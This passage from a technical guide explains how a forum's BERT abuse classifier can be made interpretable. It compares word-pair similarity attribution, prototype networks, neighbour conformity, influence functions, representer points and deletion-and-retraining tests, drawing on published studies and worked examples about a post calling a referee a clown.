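Colours also don't show which words in one text match which words in the other. In *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders*, Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2023) compute a table with a row for each token of the first text and a column for each token of the second. The entries add up to the similarity score, measured as a dot product. In the table for one pair of sentences, "not … good" in one sentence matched "bad" in the other.

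The method extends Integrated Gradients to two inputs. For each text, it measures how sensitive each number in the embedding is to each part of the input, averaged along the path from a neutral reference to the text. It then combines the two texts' averages.

A short list of the strongest pairs is not always a reliable summary. In 1,000 tests, the top 5% of pairs accounted for 77% of the score on average, but with a standard deviation of 133 percentage points. To get the standard deviation below 5%, Möller and colleagues had to include at least 78% of the pairs. The exact method also requires modifying and fine-tuning the model. Their best model lost little accuracy as a result, but the forum would be explaining a different classifier from the one it uses. *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (Opitz, Möller and colleagues, 2025) describes a later approximation that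 needs no such changes.

BiLRP, from *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (2020), also works on an unmodified model. It traces each number in the two embeddings back through the network, layer by layer, and multiplies the results to score every pair of tokens. In *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models* (2024), Vasileiou and Eberle tested it on a BERT model they had trained to count matching nouns in two sentences, so they knew which pairs should score highly. The average cosine similarity between the explanation and the correct pairs was 0.81 for BiLRP, 0.67 for a direct comparison of token embeddings and 0.62 for a simpler method based on second derivatives.

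The direct comparison takes much less compute, but Opitz and colleagues warn that last-layer token vectors contain a lot of context. A match between the vectors at "ref" and "idiot" may come from other words in the two posts. BiLRP avoids this problem but needs one backward pass for each number in each text's embedding. Explaining three neighbours of one post involves four texts, so it would take 4 × 768 = 3,072 passes with BERT-base.

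These methods explain dot products, but they can also help with Euclidean distance, because the dot product is the only part of the squared distance that depends on both texts. For short forum posts, LIME with one post held fixed is probably enough for reviewers, and the developers can use word pairs for cases they want to investigate.

### Prototypes with highlighted words

Fanconi, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2023), in *This Reads Like That*, built a classifier that computes its decisions from a text's similarity to training examples. It compares the text's embedding with a set of learned prototypes, multiplies each similarity by a learned weight and adds up the results. During training, they periodically replaced each prototype with the nearest training text of its class, and they kept the prototypes fixed for the last three passes through the data, so every prototype in the finished classifier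 is a real training text.

Their similarity measure is cosine similarity with a learned weight for each coordinate:

Σ wᵢuᵢvᵢ / (√Σ wᵢuᵢ² √Σ wᵢvᵢ²)

With BERT embeddings, learning these weights raised accuracy from 80.5% to 82.1% on film reviews and from 78.7% to 86.1% on news. This is further evidence that plain cosine similarity gives too much importance to coordinates that don't matter for the task.

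To choose which words to highlight, the method repeatedly deletes the word whose removal most lowers the similarity between the input and the prototype, until ten words are gone. It then highlights the smallest set of deleted words that accounts for at least 75% of the total drop. It does this for both the input and the prototype, so a prototype such as "...bright, intelligent, and humanly funny film" can have different highlights beside different reviews.

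Deleting the highlighted words from film reviews lowered the probability of the predicted class by 52.9 percentage points, compared with 19.1 for an older network that selects its own words. Keeping only the highlighted words lowered it by 2.6 points, compared with 5.8 for the older network. These are good results, but the two systems are different classifiers and choose how many words to highlight in different ways, which matters because deleting more words from a short review will usually change the prediction more.

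Fanconi and colleagues say that their classifier is less accurate than the best ordinary ones, and the network that produces the embeddings is still opaque. The forum could keep its own classifier and adopt only the highlighting procedure. Deleting words one after another helps with posts that contain several insults, because removing the first reveals the effect of the next.

### Scoring words by the neighbours' agreement

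Wallace and colleagues used neighbours to highlight the new text itself. Their score for a text, called conformity, is the share of its neighbours, counted over all layers, that belong to the predicted class. A word's importance is the drop in conformity when they remove it:

importance of word i = conformity(text) − conformity(text without word i)

Suppose 45 of the referee post's 50 neighbours are abusive. If only 20 are abusive after the developers delete "clown", the word scores 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. If 45 are still abusive after they delete "tonight", that word scores zero, even if the classifier's probability changed slightly.

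On film-review sentences averaging 20 words, the conformity method highlighted 3.65 words per sentence, compared with 5.79 for the method using the drop in the classifier's probability and 5.32 for a gradient method. Wallace and colleagues also wrote 66 positive sentences with phrases such as "terribly impressive" and used each method to rank the words from most negative to most positive. "Terribly" had an average rank of 7.9 with conformity, 1.68 with probability and 1.1 with gradients, so the two standard methods generally ranked it at or near the most negative.

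They then applied it to natural language inference, where earlier research had found words in the second sentence that give away the label. For "contradiction", these include "nobody", "sleeping" and "no". Conformity gave "no" an average importance rank of 2.53, compared with 5.74 for probability. It also ranked all the other known cues higher than probability did, except "nobody", which both methods always ranked first.

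When a text is redundant, conformity sometimes gives no word a high score. If a review praises a film in four ways, for example, removing one leaves the neighbours' labels unchanged. Tightly clustered classes would probably make this worse, because an embedding could move a long way without its neighbours' labels changing.

A more basic problem is that conformity measures support from the neighbours, while in an ordinary classifier the head decides the label. If "terribly" lowers the head's probability, colouring it as negative is correct, even if it looks odd. Wallace and colleagues let the neighbours make the prediction, so conformity suited their system, which used older networks than BERT. The forum should use conformity only as a second set of colours, to show which words keep the post among abusive neighbours.

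### Finding a cue with neighbours and checking it with LIME

Rajani and colleagues first looked for a pattern in the neighbours of a text that BERT had misclassified, then ran LIME to see whether the classifier responded to that pattern.

In one pair of sentences, the first describes a man in a white shirt and an orange shirt jumping into the air, and the second describes his feet not touching the ground. The first sentence entails the second, but BERT, trained on 1,666 pairs, predicted a contradiction. The pair's four nearest neighbours were all labelled "contradiction" and all mentioned coloured clothes. LIME gave high weights to the colour words in the pair, so they had affected the prediction.

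To remove such cues, other researchers had asked people to make small edits to the training pairs that changed the correct label. Training on the enlarged set of 8,330 pairs corrected BERT's answer, and LIME no longer highlighted the colours. But BERT now wrongly labelled another pair "contradiction", which it had correctly labelled "neutral" before. All four of that pair's new neighbours contained "not", and LIME gave "not" the highest weight.

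Rajani and colleagues then counted how often "not" occurred, and found it in about 37% of the original training pairs and 60% of the enlarged set. These counts don't show that "not" is associated with one label, but they also found that accuracy on entailment pairs containing a negation was 10% lower after training on the enlarged set.

The cue is probably more complicated than "not" meaning "contradiction". After the same training, the neighbours of the jumping man example also contained "not", but all four were labelled "entailment" and BERT classified the pair correctly. Shared colours are similarly weak evidence of a cue, because descriptions of photographs often mention clothes. Before concluding that a shared word is a cue, developers should check how often it occurs in the training set under each label.

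This procedure also reveals labelling errors. One of the neighbours containing "not" had the label "entailment", although its two sentences plainly contradict each other. Rajani and colleagues planted errors and detected them by comparing BERT's prediction with the nearest neighbour's label, with a precision of 0.84 and a recall of 0.73. On the enlarged set, where they had planted no errors, the same check flagged both real errors and correct labels. Similarity highlighting could help a person tell these apart by showing whether the flagged example matched on words that matter for the label.

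### Tracing influence to words in training examples

For influence highlighting, the developers compute an influence score for a training post and measure how it changes with each word.

Bacha and George start with a case in which the right answer is known. In ridge regression, the prediction for an input x* is exactly

Σᵢ Σₖ yᵢ xᵢₖ (Ax*)ₖ, with A = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹

Here X holds the training inputs, yᵢ is the target for example i, λ sets the penalty, and each term is the contribution of feature k of training example i. If the second feature is the only nonzero feature of x*, and only one training example has a nonzero second feature, the whole prediction comes from that feature of that example.

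Deep networks don't split up so neatly. Pezeshkpour and colleagues therefore use the gradient of the influence score with respect to the training text's token vectors, averaged into one number per token. They recommend four steps:

1. Collect difficult texts on which the classifier may rely on a spurious cue.
2. Find the influential training examples for each text, and the influential words in those examples.
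3. Count which words come up unusually often, or inspect the coloured examples for broader patterns.
4. Change the suspected cue in real texts and see whether the predictions change.

They tested this on BERT with 5,000 training reviews from the film site IMDB. Some reviews include a rating such as "8/10", which reveals the answer the classifier is meant to work out from the text. Replacing each rating r with 10 − r changed the prediction for 34 of 100 test reviews, so the classifier was using the ratings. They then checked whether each method's top five words included a number from 1 to 10.

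| Method | Reviews with a rating in the top five |
|---|---|
| Gradients on the test review | 64% |
| Integrated Gradients on the test review | 78% |
| Euclidean distance + gradients | 84% |
| Euclidean distance + Integrated Gradients | 53% |
| Euclidean distance + logistic regression | 99% |
| Relative influence + gradients | 98% |
| Relative influence + Integrated Gradients | 78% |
| Relative influence + logistic regression | 48% |

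Three of the six combinations did no better than Integrated Gradients alone, so combining the methods does not guarantee an improvement. The gradient-based combinations also used the top and bottom 10% of the training set, or 1,000 reviews per prediction, which is far more than a person would read.

The best combination fits a logistic regression that uses the words in the training reviews to distinguish those closest to the review being explained from those most distant, then returns the words with the largest weights. The forum could do this in minutes. However, the most distant reviews probably have mostly the opposite label, so some of the returned words may separate the classes in general, regardless of which review is being explained.

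Pezeshkpour and colleagues also looked for a pattern that no single word reveals. Classifiers trained on natural language inference often predict entailment when two sentences share many words. In HANS, a test set built to expose this tendency, every word of the second sentence also appears in the first, so ordinary highlighting can't separate overlapping words from others. Retrieving training pairs by similarity, measured as Euclidean distance, worked clearly better than retrieving them by relative influence. The top word appeared in both sentences of the retrieved pair 72% or 81% of the time with Euclidean distance, compared with 38% or 40% with relative influence and 17% for a random choice.

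### Checking suspected cues

The last step of the procedure matters most, because a pattern in the highlights is only a hypothesis. Pezeshkpour and colleagues studied a set of tweets labelled for hate speech and offensive language. They counted the most prominent words in influential training tweets, leaving out known terms of abuse, and found "@", "white", "trash", "!", "you" and "is". They then replaced each of these with BERT's mask token in tweets that contained it.

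| Masked token | Predictions that changed |
|---|---|
| white | 33.3% |
| you | 13.6% |
| is | 12.5% |
| @ | 10.5% |
| ! | 7.6% |
| trash | 5.0% |
| Random token | 1.8% |

The classifier clearly depended on these tokens, but masking cannot show that a cue is spurious. "@" and "is" have no real bearing on whether a tweet is offensive, but "white" and "trash" together form an insult, so those two words may be valid cues.

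For yes/no questions about a passage, many influential training examples had the same form as the test question, "Is X the same as Y?" Rewording the questions tested whether the classifier was following their meaning. Changing the wording to "Is X and Y the same?" changed 10% of predictions, though it should have changed none. Changing it to "Is X different from Y?" reversed only 23% of predictions, though it should have reversed all of them. The second result is particularly strong evidence that the classifier was not following the meaning of the question.

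To check their image highlights, Bacha and George kept only the most influential 20% of a training picture's pixels and took one more training step on them. The loss on the test picture fell by 0.078 on average, while keeping a random 20% raised it by 0.083. The advantage shrank as they kept more pixels and was no longer clear at 70%. A similar test on text would train on only the highlighted words of a training post, which would show directly whether those words account for the post's influence.

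### From a highlighted word back to its source

The forum's developers may want to know why the classifier responds to "ref" at all. In *Pair the Dots*, Meng, Fan and colleagues (2020) first find the word with the largest gradient in the new text. They then use influence functions to estimate how each training example changed that gradient, rather than how it changed the prediction. To find the responsible words in a training example, they replace one word at a time with an "unknown" token and compare the estimates.

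One film review called lowering your expectations "the best way" to hope to enjoy the film. The classifier wrongly focused on "best". The training examples responsible included "in fact, the best in recent memory" and "another best of the year selection", where "best" is praise. Seeing the highlighted word alongside these examples makes the mistake clear at once, which would be difficult with only the highlighted review or a list of similar reviews. But demonstrations like this one are selected, and don't show how often the method finds the true source of a mistake.

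A token in a training example can influence a large language model both as input and as a prediction target. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) separates these two kinds of influence. Because recomputing the gradients for every changed token takes a lot of compute, it calculates all the token scores at once, using ordinary backpropagation. A classifier with its own head learns to predict only the label, so only the influence of input tokens applies. For a model that writes its label as text, both kinds could matter.

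### Nine students look for planted cues

Pezeshkpour and colleagues also tested whether people could use these explanations to find a spurious cue. They edited IMDB reviews so that certain words were associated with a label in the training set but not in the test set. They inserted six neutral adjectives, such as "cinematic" and "mysterious", into positive reviews. The other cues were common first names and gendered pronouns.

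Nine graduate students in language processing and machine learning each did three tasks, with a different explanation method and type of cue in each. They saw explanations for ten misclassified reviews, could try their own texts on the classifier, and then named the most likely cues and the label that went with each.

| Explanation | Cues found | Texts tried | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influential training reviews | 3.7% | 6.4 | 8.0 |
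| Highlighted test review | 31.6% | 22.1 | 8.2 |
| Influential training reviews with highlighted words | 47.0% | 28.6 | 10.1 |

Whole training reviews were almost useless, and most students gave up on them early. Highlighting words in those reviews made them much more useful. The advantage over an ordinary highlighted review is less certain because only nine people took part, all from the researchers' own institutions. Students also spent more time and tried more texts with the combined method, though the highlights may have given them better ideas to try.

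The study retrieved training reviews by relative influence rather than embedding distance, so it doesn't show that highlighted nearest neighbours would work as well. Forum posts are much shorter than film reviews, so unhighlighted examples should be easier to read. Each task used only one method, so the study did not test showing a highlighted new text alongside highlighted training texts.

### A combined display

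The forum could still offer that arrangement. For the referee post, the reviewer would see:

Abusive, 88%. The **ref** was a **clown** again tonight.

*Bold: removing this word lowers the probability of "abusive".*

| Nearest training posts | Label | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|
| What a **clown** of a **ref** | abusive | 0.7 |
| **Ref** needs his eyes tested, useless **idiot** | abusive | 1.0 |
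| Same **ref** as last week, same result | acceptable | 1.4 |

*Bold: removing this word makes the training post less similar to the new one. A distance of 1.0 is typical. Of the 50 nearest posts, 41 are abusive.*

The top line uses decision highlighting and the table uses similarity highlighting, so they should have different colours as well as separate captions. Similarity highlighting suits the table because the developers chose these posts by distance. If they had chosen the posts by influence, the table would need influence highlighting and a different caption.

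### When the parts conflict

Sometimes the two parts will highlight different words. If the decision depends mainly on "clown" but the neighbours match the post only on "ref", they share its topic but provide little evidence about whether it is an insult. The developers could then try head-weighted distance, which ignores much of what doesn't affect the score.

If "ref" is highlighted darkly in the post but is rare in the post's neighbours, the developers can search the whole training set for it. Suppose 60% of posts with "ref" are abusive, compared with 10% of all posts. "Ref" is then probably a spurious cue, and the developers should replace it with "linesman" or "goalkeeper" in a few dozen posts to see whether the classifier's label changes. They should also try this in harmless posts, where a false accusation would matter most.

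Conversely, a word may be dark in many neighbours but absent from the new post. It may be a harmless synonym, as "idiot" is for "clown", or a cue like the red square, whose absence affects the decision. Adding the word to the new post and running the classifier again would help tell these apart.

When most neighbours have a different label from the prediction, the highlighting can suggest what to check. If the neighbours match on the words that drive the decision, their labels are worth checking, because moderators may have treated similar posts inconsistently. If they match on other words, they are weak evidence against the prediction.

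Opitz and colleagues advise treating different explanations of similarity as independent evidence, since none is certain to be the true one. That advice is sensible here too, but the parts of this display are only partly independent. They all come from the same classifier, and LIME may have produced both sets of colours. Two matching LIME highlights are therefore weaker evidence than one highlight combined with a successful replacement test.

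Reviewers won't have time for most of these checks. When parts of the explanation conflict, reviewers should judge the post by the forum's rules and send the case to the developers, who can look for the same conflict in other posts.

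## Testing whether the retrieved examples matter to the model

If the forum deleted all its training posts, the classifier would label new posts exactly as before. Fine-tuning used those posts to set the weights, and the classifier now uses only those weights to label a post. The reviewer's table comes from a separate search, so a training post's closeness to the new post doesn't show that the label depends on that training post. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction between similarity and influence for models that retrieve training texts with their own encoder, and does not claim that those texts influenced the output.

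### Writing a score as a sum over training posts

In one special case, the link between training embeddings and a new score is exact. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, proved it for networks that end in a linear head. Suppose the head has no constants and training minimises

(1/n) Σ Lᵢ + λ‖W‖²

where Lᵢ is the loss on training post i, n is the number of posts and ‖W‖² is the sum of the head's squared weights. The second term, known as L2 regularisation, keeps the weights small, and λ sets its strength. Suppose also that training has reached a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. For the head's weights, this means

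(1/n) Σ ∂Lᵢ/∂W + 2λW = 0

The scores for post i are Whᵢ. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the chain rule gives ∂Lᵢ/∂W = (pᵢ − yᵢ)hᵢᵀ, where pᵢ holds the predicted probabilities and yᵢ holds 1 for the post's label and 0 for every other class. Solving for W gives

W = Σ αᵢhᵢᵀ, with αᵢ = (yᵢ − pᵢ) / 2λn

and multiplying by the new post's embedding h gives its scores:

z = Wh = Σ αᵢ(hᵢ·h)

Each class score is therefore a sum over all training posts. Each term is the dot product of two embeddings times a weight that depends on how far the classifier's probabilities are from the training post's label. A post labelled "abusive" has a positive weight for "abusive" and a negative one for "acceptable". Yeh and colleagues call training examples with positive terms excitatory and those with negative terms inhibitory.

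Here are four terms of the sum for the referee post's "abusive" score, with invented numbers and without the common factor 1/2λn:

| Training post | Label | Probability of its own label | Dot product | Term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What a clown of a ref | abusive | 0.99 | 200 | +2.0 |
| Ref needs his eyes tested, useless idiot | abusive | 0.98 | 190 | +3.8 |
| Same ref as last week, same result | acceptable | 0.95 | 170 | −8.5 |
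| Another masterclass from the linesman | abusive | 0.40 | 90 | +54.0 |

The sarcastic post in the last row is too far from the new one to be among its three nearest neighbours. But it adds about nine times as much to the score as the first two posts together, because the classifier gets it wrong and it strongly influenced the head's weights.

A plain neighbour list leaves out the weights αᵢ. It also ranks posts by distance, whereas the sum uses dot products, so the list ignores the extra effect of long vectors. And it shows only k posts, although thousands of small terms from the rest of the training set could add up to more than the terms for those k posts.

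Inhibitory examples can explain errors that neighbours with the predicted label would not. In one case from Yeh and colleagues, an image network misclassified an antelope as a deer. The most inhibitory training images showed antelopes together with other animals, but were labelled as those other animals. Training on those labels had made the network less likely to predict "antelope".

### Where the exact sum stops being exact

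The forum's classifier doesn't meet the conditions. BERT fine-tuning usually stops after a few passes, but Yeh and colleagues say the method needs a very precise stationary point. For an already trained network, they keep the embeddings fixed and refit only the head, with the L2 penalty, to reproduce the original network's outputs. On CIFAR-10, this took less than a minute, and the correlation between the refitted and original probabilities was almost 1.

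This takes little enough computation to be practical for the forum, but it changes what the weights mean. The refitted head is trained on the original network's probabilities instead of the moderators' labels, so those probabilities replace yᵢ in the formula. If a moderator wrongly labelled a harmless post "abusive" but the classifier gives "acceptable" a high probability, the post will generally count towards "acceptable" in the new sum. The terms therefore describe how to rebuild the head from the training embeddings, but not which labels the original head was trained on.

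The size of a post's term doesn't predict what would happen if the model were trained without that post, either. If the training set holds forty copies of one insult, each copy has an equal term. If one copy is deleted and the model is retrained, the terms of the other thirty-nine grow to make up for most of the missing term. The sum also treats the embeddings as fixed, although the training posts shaped them too. Madsen and colleagues consider this the method's main drawback compared with influence functions, which can cover the whole network.

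### Deleting the most retrieved examples

Rajani and colleagues tested their neighbour search by deleting the 10% of BERT's 1,666 training sentence pairs that the search retrieved most often. They then retrained the model from the start and measured accuracy again, averaging over three random seeds. Accuracy fell by 4.6%, compared with 1.2% when they deleted the same number of pairs at random. When they raised the share to 30%, accuracy fell by a further 6%, compared with a further 4% for random deletion.

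They conclude that a prediction for a specific text is highly correlated with its neighbours in the training set, but their experiment supports a weaker claim. They deleted pairs that appear in many lists and measured accuracy over a whole test set, which shows that frequently retrieved pairs are more useful to BERT than average ones. This means the search doesn't mainly return irrelevant hubs. But a reviewer wants to know whether the posts shown beside one decision had anything to do with it, and testing that requires deletions specific to each text.

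### Fifty neighbours and five hundred

Pezeshkpour, Wallace and colleagues (2021), some of whom later developed training-feature attribution, ran that experiment in *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP*. They fine-tuned BERT on 6,920 film-review sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) and on 10,000 sentence pairs from MNLI, a large natural language inference dataset. They picked 50 test texts from each. For every text and every method, they deleted the 50 or 500 top-ranked training examples, retrained BERT, and recorded the change in the probability of the class the original model had predicted. With eight methods, that makes 800 retraining runs per dataset. The gradient-based methods used only the head's weights.

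| Examples deleted | SST, 50 | SST, 500 | MNLI, 50 | MNLI, 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.028 | −0.021 | −0.039 | −0.029 |
| Euclidean neighbours | −0.028 | −0.540 | −0.102 | −0.266 |
| Cosine neighbours | −0.072 | −0.430 | −0.088 | −0.306 |
| Highest dot product | −0.059 | −0.513 | −0.106 | −0.273 |
| Influence function | −0.054 | −0.526 | −0.042 | −0.407 |
| Representer values | −0.114 | −0.490 | −0.002 | −0.230 |
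| Gradient dot product | −0.058 | −0.516 | −0.022 | −0.446 |
| Gradient cosine | −0.082 | −0.528 | −0.030 | −0.279 |

Deleting 500 Euclidean neighbours of a film-review sentence caused an average fall of 0.540, which is enough to reverse most predictions. No other method in the table did better on SST. Deleting 50 neighbours had no more effect than deleting 50 random sentences.

On MNLI, by contrast, deleting fifty neighbours had a larger effect than deleting fifty examples chosen by the influence function or the gradient dot product, which both did about as well as chance. But with 500 deletions, those two methods clearly beat all three similarity measures. So neither family is better in general, and the result depends on how many examples we delete.

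### What deletion and retraining can establish

The random rows help in judging the small numbers. Deleting 500 random examples lowered the probability no more than deleting 50, so most of that fall probably comes from retraining itself. Retraining with the examples in a different order changes the probabilities somewhat. The experiment follows the class that the first network preferred, so the second network is more likely to rate that class lower than higher.

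The random results had a standard deviation of about 0.02, so the −0.028 for Euclidean neighbours does not show an effect. The cosine result of −0.072 looks better. But Pezeshkpour and colleagues report that the Euclidean and cosine lists overlapped heavily, so part of the gap between the two results may also be noise.

Some arithmetic shows why nobody tests the three posts on a reviewer's screen this way. Suppose retraining alone changes a post's probability with a standard deviation of s, and deleting some examples changes it by δ on average. To make δ twice its standard error, the developers need about

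m = 8s² / δ²

retraining runs with the examples and the same number without them. If s is 0.1 and δ is 0.5, one run of each will do. If δ is 0.05, they need 32 of each. A single post out of 100,000 might change the probability by 0.001, and then they would need 80,000.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, list this sensitivity to retraining among the reasons to doubt leave-one-out results. Another is that these results tend to miss the effects of groups of examples. For example, deleting all forty copies of one insult might reverse a prediction, even if deleting any one of them changes nothing.

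Deleting a large group has the opposite weakness, because we can't divide the effect among its members. The 500 SST sentences were 7% of the training set, which for the forum would be about 7,200 posts. Twenty of the 500 may have caused most of the effect, or all of them may have contributed a little, so we can't conclude that the nearest three mattered more than the next 497.

If the forum repeated the experiment, I would also want a stricter control. The 500 nearest neighbours of a positive review are probably nearly all positive, while 500 random sentences have mixed labels, so some of the large effect could come from removing examples of mostly one label. The developers could compare removing the neighbours with removing random posts that have the same labels, and with removing the nearest posts according to an off-the-shelf embedding model. If the second comparison showed no difference,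 the classifier's own embeddings would have added nothing beyond ordinary similarity of topic and wording.

### Agreement, cost and shared words

Pezeshkpour and colleagues also compared the rankings directly, using 100 test texts and 500 training texts from each dataset. Influence functions ranked examples much the same way whether computed for BERT's top five layers or for the head alone, and leaving out the Hessian made little difference. But rankings by embedding similarity correlated only modestly with rankings by gradients. Two methods can therefore have similar effects in a deletion test while choosing fairly different examples. This would make sense if many groups of 500 examples can each undermine the same prediction.

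The methods differed greatly in speed. On a graphics card from 2015, scoring the training set for one SST sentence took about five minutes with influence functions for five layers, under 0.01 seconds with influence functions for the head, and under 0.0001 seconds with embedding similarity. For all 1,821 test sentences, influence functions for five layers would take about six days, and embedding similarity would take under 0.2 seconds.

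One check used altered copies of training sentences as the texts to explain. When one random token in an SST sentence was replaced, Euclidean distance still ranked the original first 99.9% of the time, and gradient cosine 95.9%. Influence functions almost never ranked it first, because examples with very large gradients again came first. Oddly, deleting a token instead lowered the Euclidean figure to 66.5%. A reviewer would certainly expect to see the near-copy, but this check tests similarity rather than influence. A training sentence that was already easy to classify may have had little influence, even on the prediction for its own copy.

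The most informative check was for word overlap, the spurious cue that HANS was built to expose. Pezeshkpour and colleagues measured this overlap within the top-ranked training pair for each HANS pair that BERT wrongly labelled "entailment".

| Method | Average word overlap |
|---|---|
| Random training pair | 0.40 |
| Euclidean or cosine, separate embedding model | 0.39 or 0.38 |
| Euclidean or cosine, BERT classifier | 0.56 |
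| Dot product, BERT classifier | 0.44 |
| Influence function | 0.43 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.55 |

The nearest neighbours in the classifier's embedding space reflected the cue, while the influence functions barely did. Gradient cosine matched the neighbours, so the improvement probably came from dividing by vector length rather than from using embeddings instead of gradients. The separate embedding model did no better than chance. This is good evidence that searching with the classifier's own embeddings can reveal something about the classifier that a general search engine would miss.

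### Evidence from larger models

Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, repeated the comparison of rankings with 12 methods and seven language models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models on five datasets, including instructions, code and reading comprehension. Rank correlations were considerably lower than for BERT, and negligible between embedding and gradient methods.

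Schoenegger and Roth also ran an easier test of whether one method's scores can predict which of two training documents another method ranks higher. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only for methods of the same kind. Between kinds, only word-overlap and embedding methods predicted each other with more than 65% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. They therefore advise against using a method that needs little compute to preselect examples for one of another kind that needs more. This is a reason against computing influence only for a text's nearest neighbours.

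Their models generated text, and they warn that classification may differ. They also compared the models' own hidden states using the raw dot product, which long vectors can dominate. Standardised distance might therefore agree somewhat better with gradients, but the agreement would have to be much better before a list of neighbours could replace an influence ranking.

We can't tell from low agreement which method is right. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark with known answers. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, an open language model, on invented facts, such as the output of a made-up function that always returns the same value. The model can only have learned each fact from the documents that state it, so a good method should rank those documents first.

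Comparing the last token's final-layer vectors, the method closest to the forum's search, did poorly in every setting. BM25, a standard search formula that ranks documents by shared words and gives rare words more weight, did well throughout because each question shared distinctive words with its source documents. Most gradient methods did badly. TRAK and EK-FAC both approximate influence functions. TRAK recovered about 90% of the sources when each fact had one document, but less than 10% when each fact had 50. EK-FAC recovered about 70% and 45% in the same two settings.

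Part of the trouble was the same factor that shrinks the representer weights of easy examples. If p is the probability of the correct answer, then

gradient of −log p = (1 − p) × gradient of −log(p / (1 − p))

When the model predicts a word confidently, 1 − p is close to zero and the word contributes almost nothing to the calculation, even if it states the fact in question. Yu and colleagues switched to the loss on the right, known as negative log-odds, and averaged only the highest-scoring tokens of each document. Recall rose by 35 to 72 percentage points across six methods.

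On the head of a two-class classifier, the same switch reduces the gradient dot product to the dot product of the two embeddings, much as gradient cosine reduces to cosine similarity. The sign flips when the labels differ. Any real gain for the forum would therefore have to come from the gradients of earlier layers.

Yu and colleagues checked the new loss with a deletion test on a separate benchmark of real facts, using eight retraining seeds. At the largest number of deletions, the new loss increased the drop in factual accuracy from 8% to 40% for TRAK and from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC. A detail in how an influence method is calculated can therefore make the method look weak.

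*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) reported much better results for final-layer similarity. On three benchmarks, final-layer similarity was better than influence functions at matching test texts to training texts of the same class. On two of them, fine-tuning on the examples it selected also produced better models than fine-tuning on those selected by influence functions. The two findings are compatible. Final-layer vectors separate classes well, so their neighbours usually come from the right class, but finding the particular documents a model learned something from is harder. A forum reviewer is therefore more justified in reading the neighbours as "posts of this kind" than as "the posts that caused this".

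*DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark whose tasks include filtering toxic training data, found that no method was best at every task and that simple baselines were sometimes good enough. *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2025) trains embeddings whose dot products serve as influence scores. This keeps the search fast but requires training another model.

### A test with a known cause

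Sindlinger and colleagues designed an experiment that the forum could adapt. They trained language models with and without all the training sentences that had some property, such as a particular grammatical construction. If only the model trained with them learned the construction, they knew which sentences had taught it and could check whether influence functions found them. On average the top-ranked sentences were relevant, but many did not contain the construction.

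The forum's developers could train a second classifier without any of the abusive posts that contain "ref". If "ref" no longer raises the probability of "abusive", those posts were the source of the cue. The developers can then take harmless posts about referees that the first classifier labels abusive, and count how many of the removed posts are among their 50 nearest neighbours. They should run BM25 on the same posts for comparison, because any search by shared words will also find posts with "ref". This tests the claim the reviewer cares about and needs only two classifiers, or a few more to allow for retraining noise.

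### Letting the neighbours decide

The forum could also avoid the problem by making the examples part of the decision. In *Wrapper Boxes*, Su, Li and Lease (2023) fine-tune a network as usual, discard its final predictions and train a simple classifier on its embeddings. In one version, the k nearest training texts determine the label by vote. The other versions use a decision tree or a handful of clusters with a label each.

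With DeBERTa-large, a relative of BERT, using the neighbours' vote changed accuracy by less than 1% on both toxic statements and natural language inference. But recall on the toxic statements fell by more than 5%, so the new classifier missed more of them. For a forum, that may matter more than the small change in accuracy.

Su and colleagues state that the explanation is faithful to the new classifier, not to the original network. The two can give different labels, and the neighbours don't establish why the linear head chose its own. A forum that keeps the linear head for decisions but shows the wrapper's neighbours still cannot be sure that those examples mattered to the decision.

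Even for the new classifier, the explanation is complete only if it shows all 50 texts that voted. The nearest three may have a different majority label from the full set.

Su and colleagues also asked which training texts someone would have to remove to change a decision, which a person contesting the decision might want to know. They always found such a set for the neighbours' vote, because deleting enough neighbours with the winning label must eventually change the majority. The sets were large, with a median of 211 texts for the toxic statements, or about 3% of the training set. An earlier method based on influence functions, applied to logistic regression on the same embeddings, proposed a set for about 90% of the inference pairs, but deleting those texts and retraining changed the decision in fewer than 1% of cases.

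These deletions did not change the embeddings. The network had already learned from the deleted posts during fine-tuning, so deleting a post removes its vote but not its effect on the other posts' embeddings, as Su and colleagues acknowledge. If a forum user objects to a mislabelled training post, the developers would have to fine-tune again without it to remove its influence fully.

### Prototype networks

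Voting among stored texts uses the whole training set, whereas prototype networks, such as Fanconi and colleagues' classifier, use a smaller set of learned vectors. *Proto-lm* (Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour, 2023) also scores each class with a weighted sum of similarities to prototypes. Training pulls texts towards some prototypes of their own class and pushes them away from prototypes of other classes. The system makes each prototype readable by showing the training text of the same class whose encoding is nearest to it. With BERT-base, it classified 93.6% of film-review sentences correctly, against 93.2% for an ordinary classifier.

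Xie and colleagues describe these explanations as faithful because anyone can see how much each prototype adds to the score. To support this, they removed the most similar prototypes from the calculation, and the model's confidence generally fell further the more they removed.

Two years later, all three co-wrote *Bridging the Faithfulness Gap in Prototypical Models* (Koulogeorge, Xie and colleagues, 2025), which identifies two faults in such systems, including their own. The first is that the displays rank prototypes by similarity and ignore the weights. Suppose a post has a similarity of 0.9 to a prototype whose weight for "abusive" is 0.5, and a similarity of 0.6 to another whose weight is 2. The first prototype adds 0.45 to the score and the second adds 1.2, but the display would put the first on top. Negative weights make the problem worse, because a class can then win mainly through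 the post's distance from prototypes that count against it.

The second fault is that the training text shown to the reader plays no part in the decision. The model calculates with the prototype vector, and the text only lies near that vector. In the two systems measured, every prototype was some distance from the text shown for it.

To fix these faults, they rank prototypes by weight times similarity, require all weights to be positive, and move each prototype onto the nearest training embedding after training. Fanconi and colleagues' classifier avoids the second fault because its prototypes are already real training texts.

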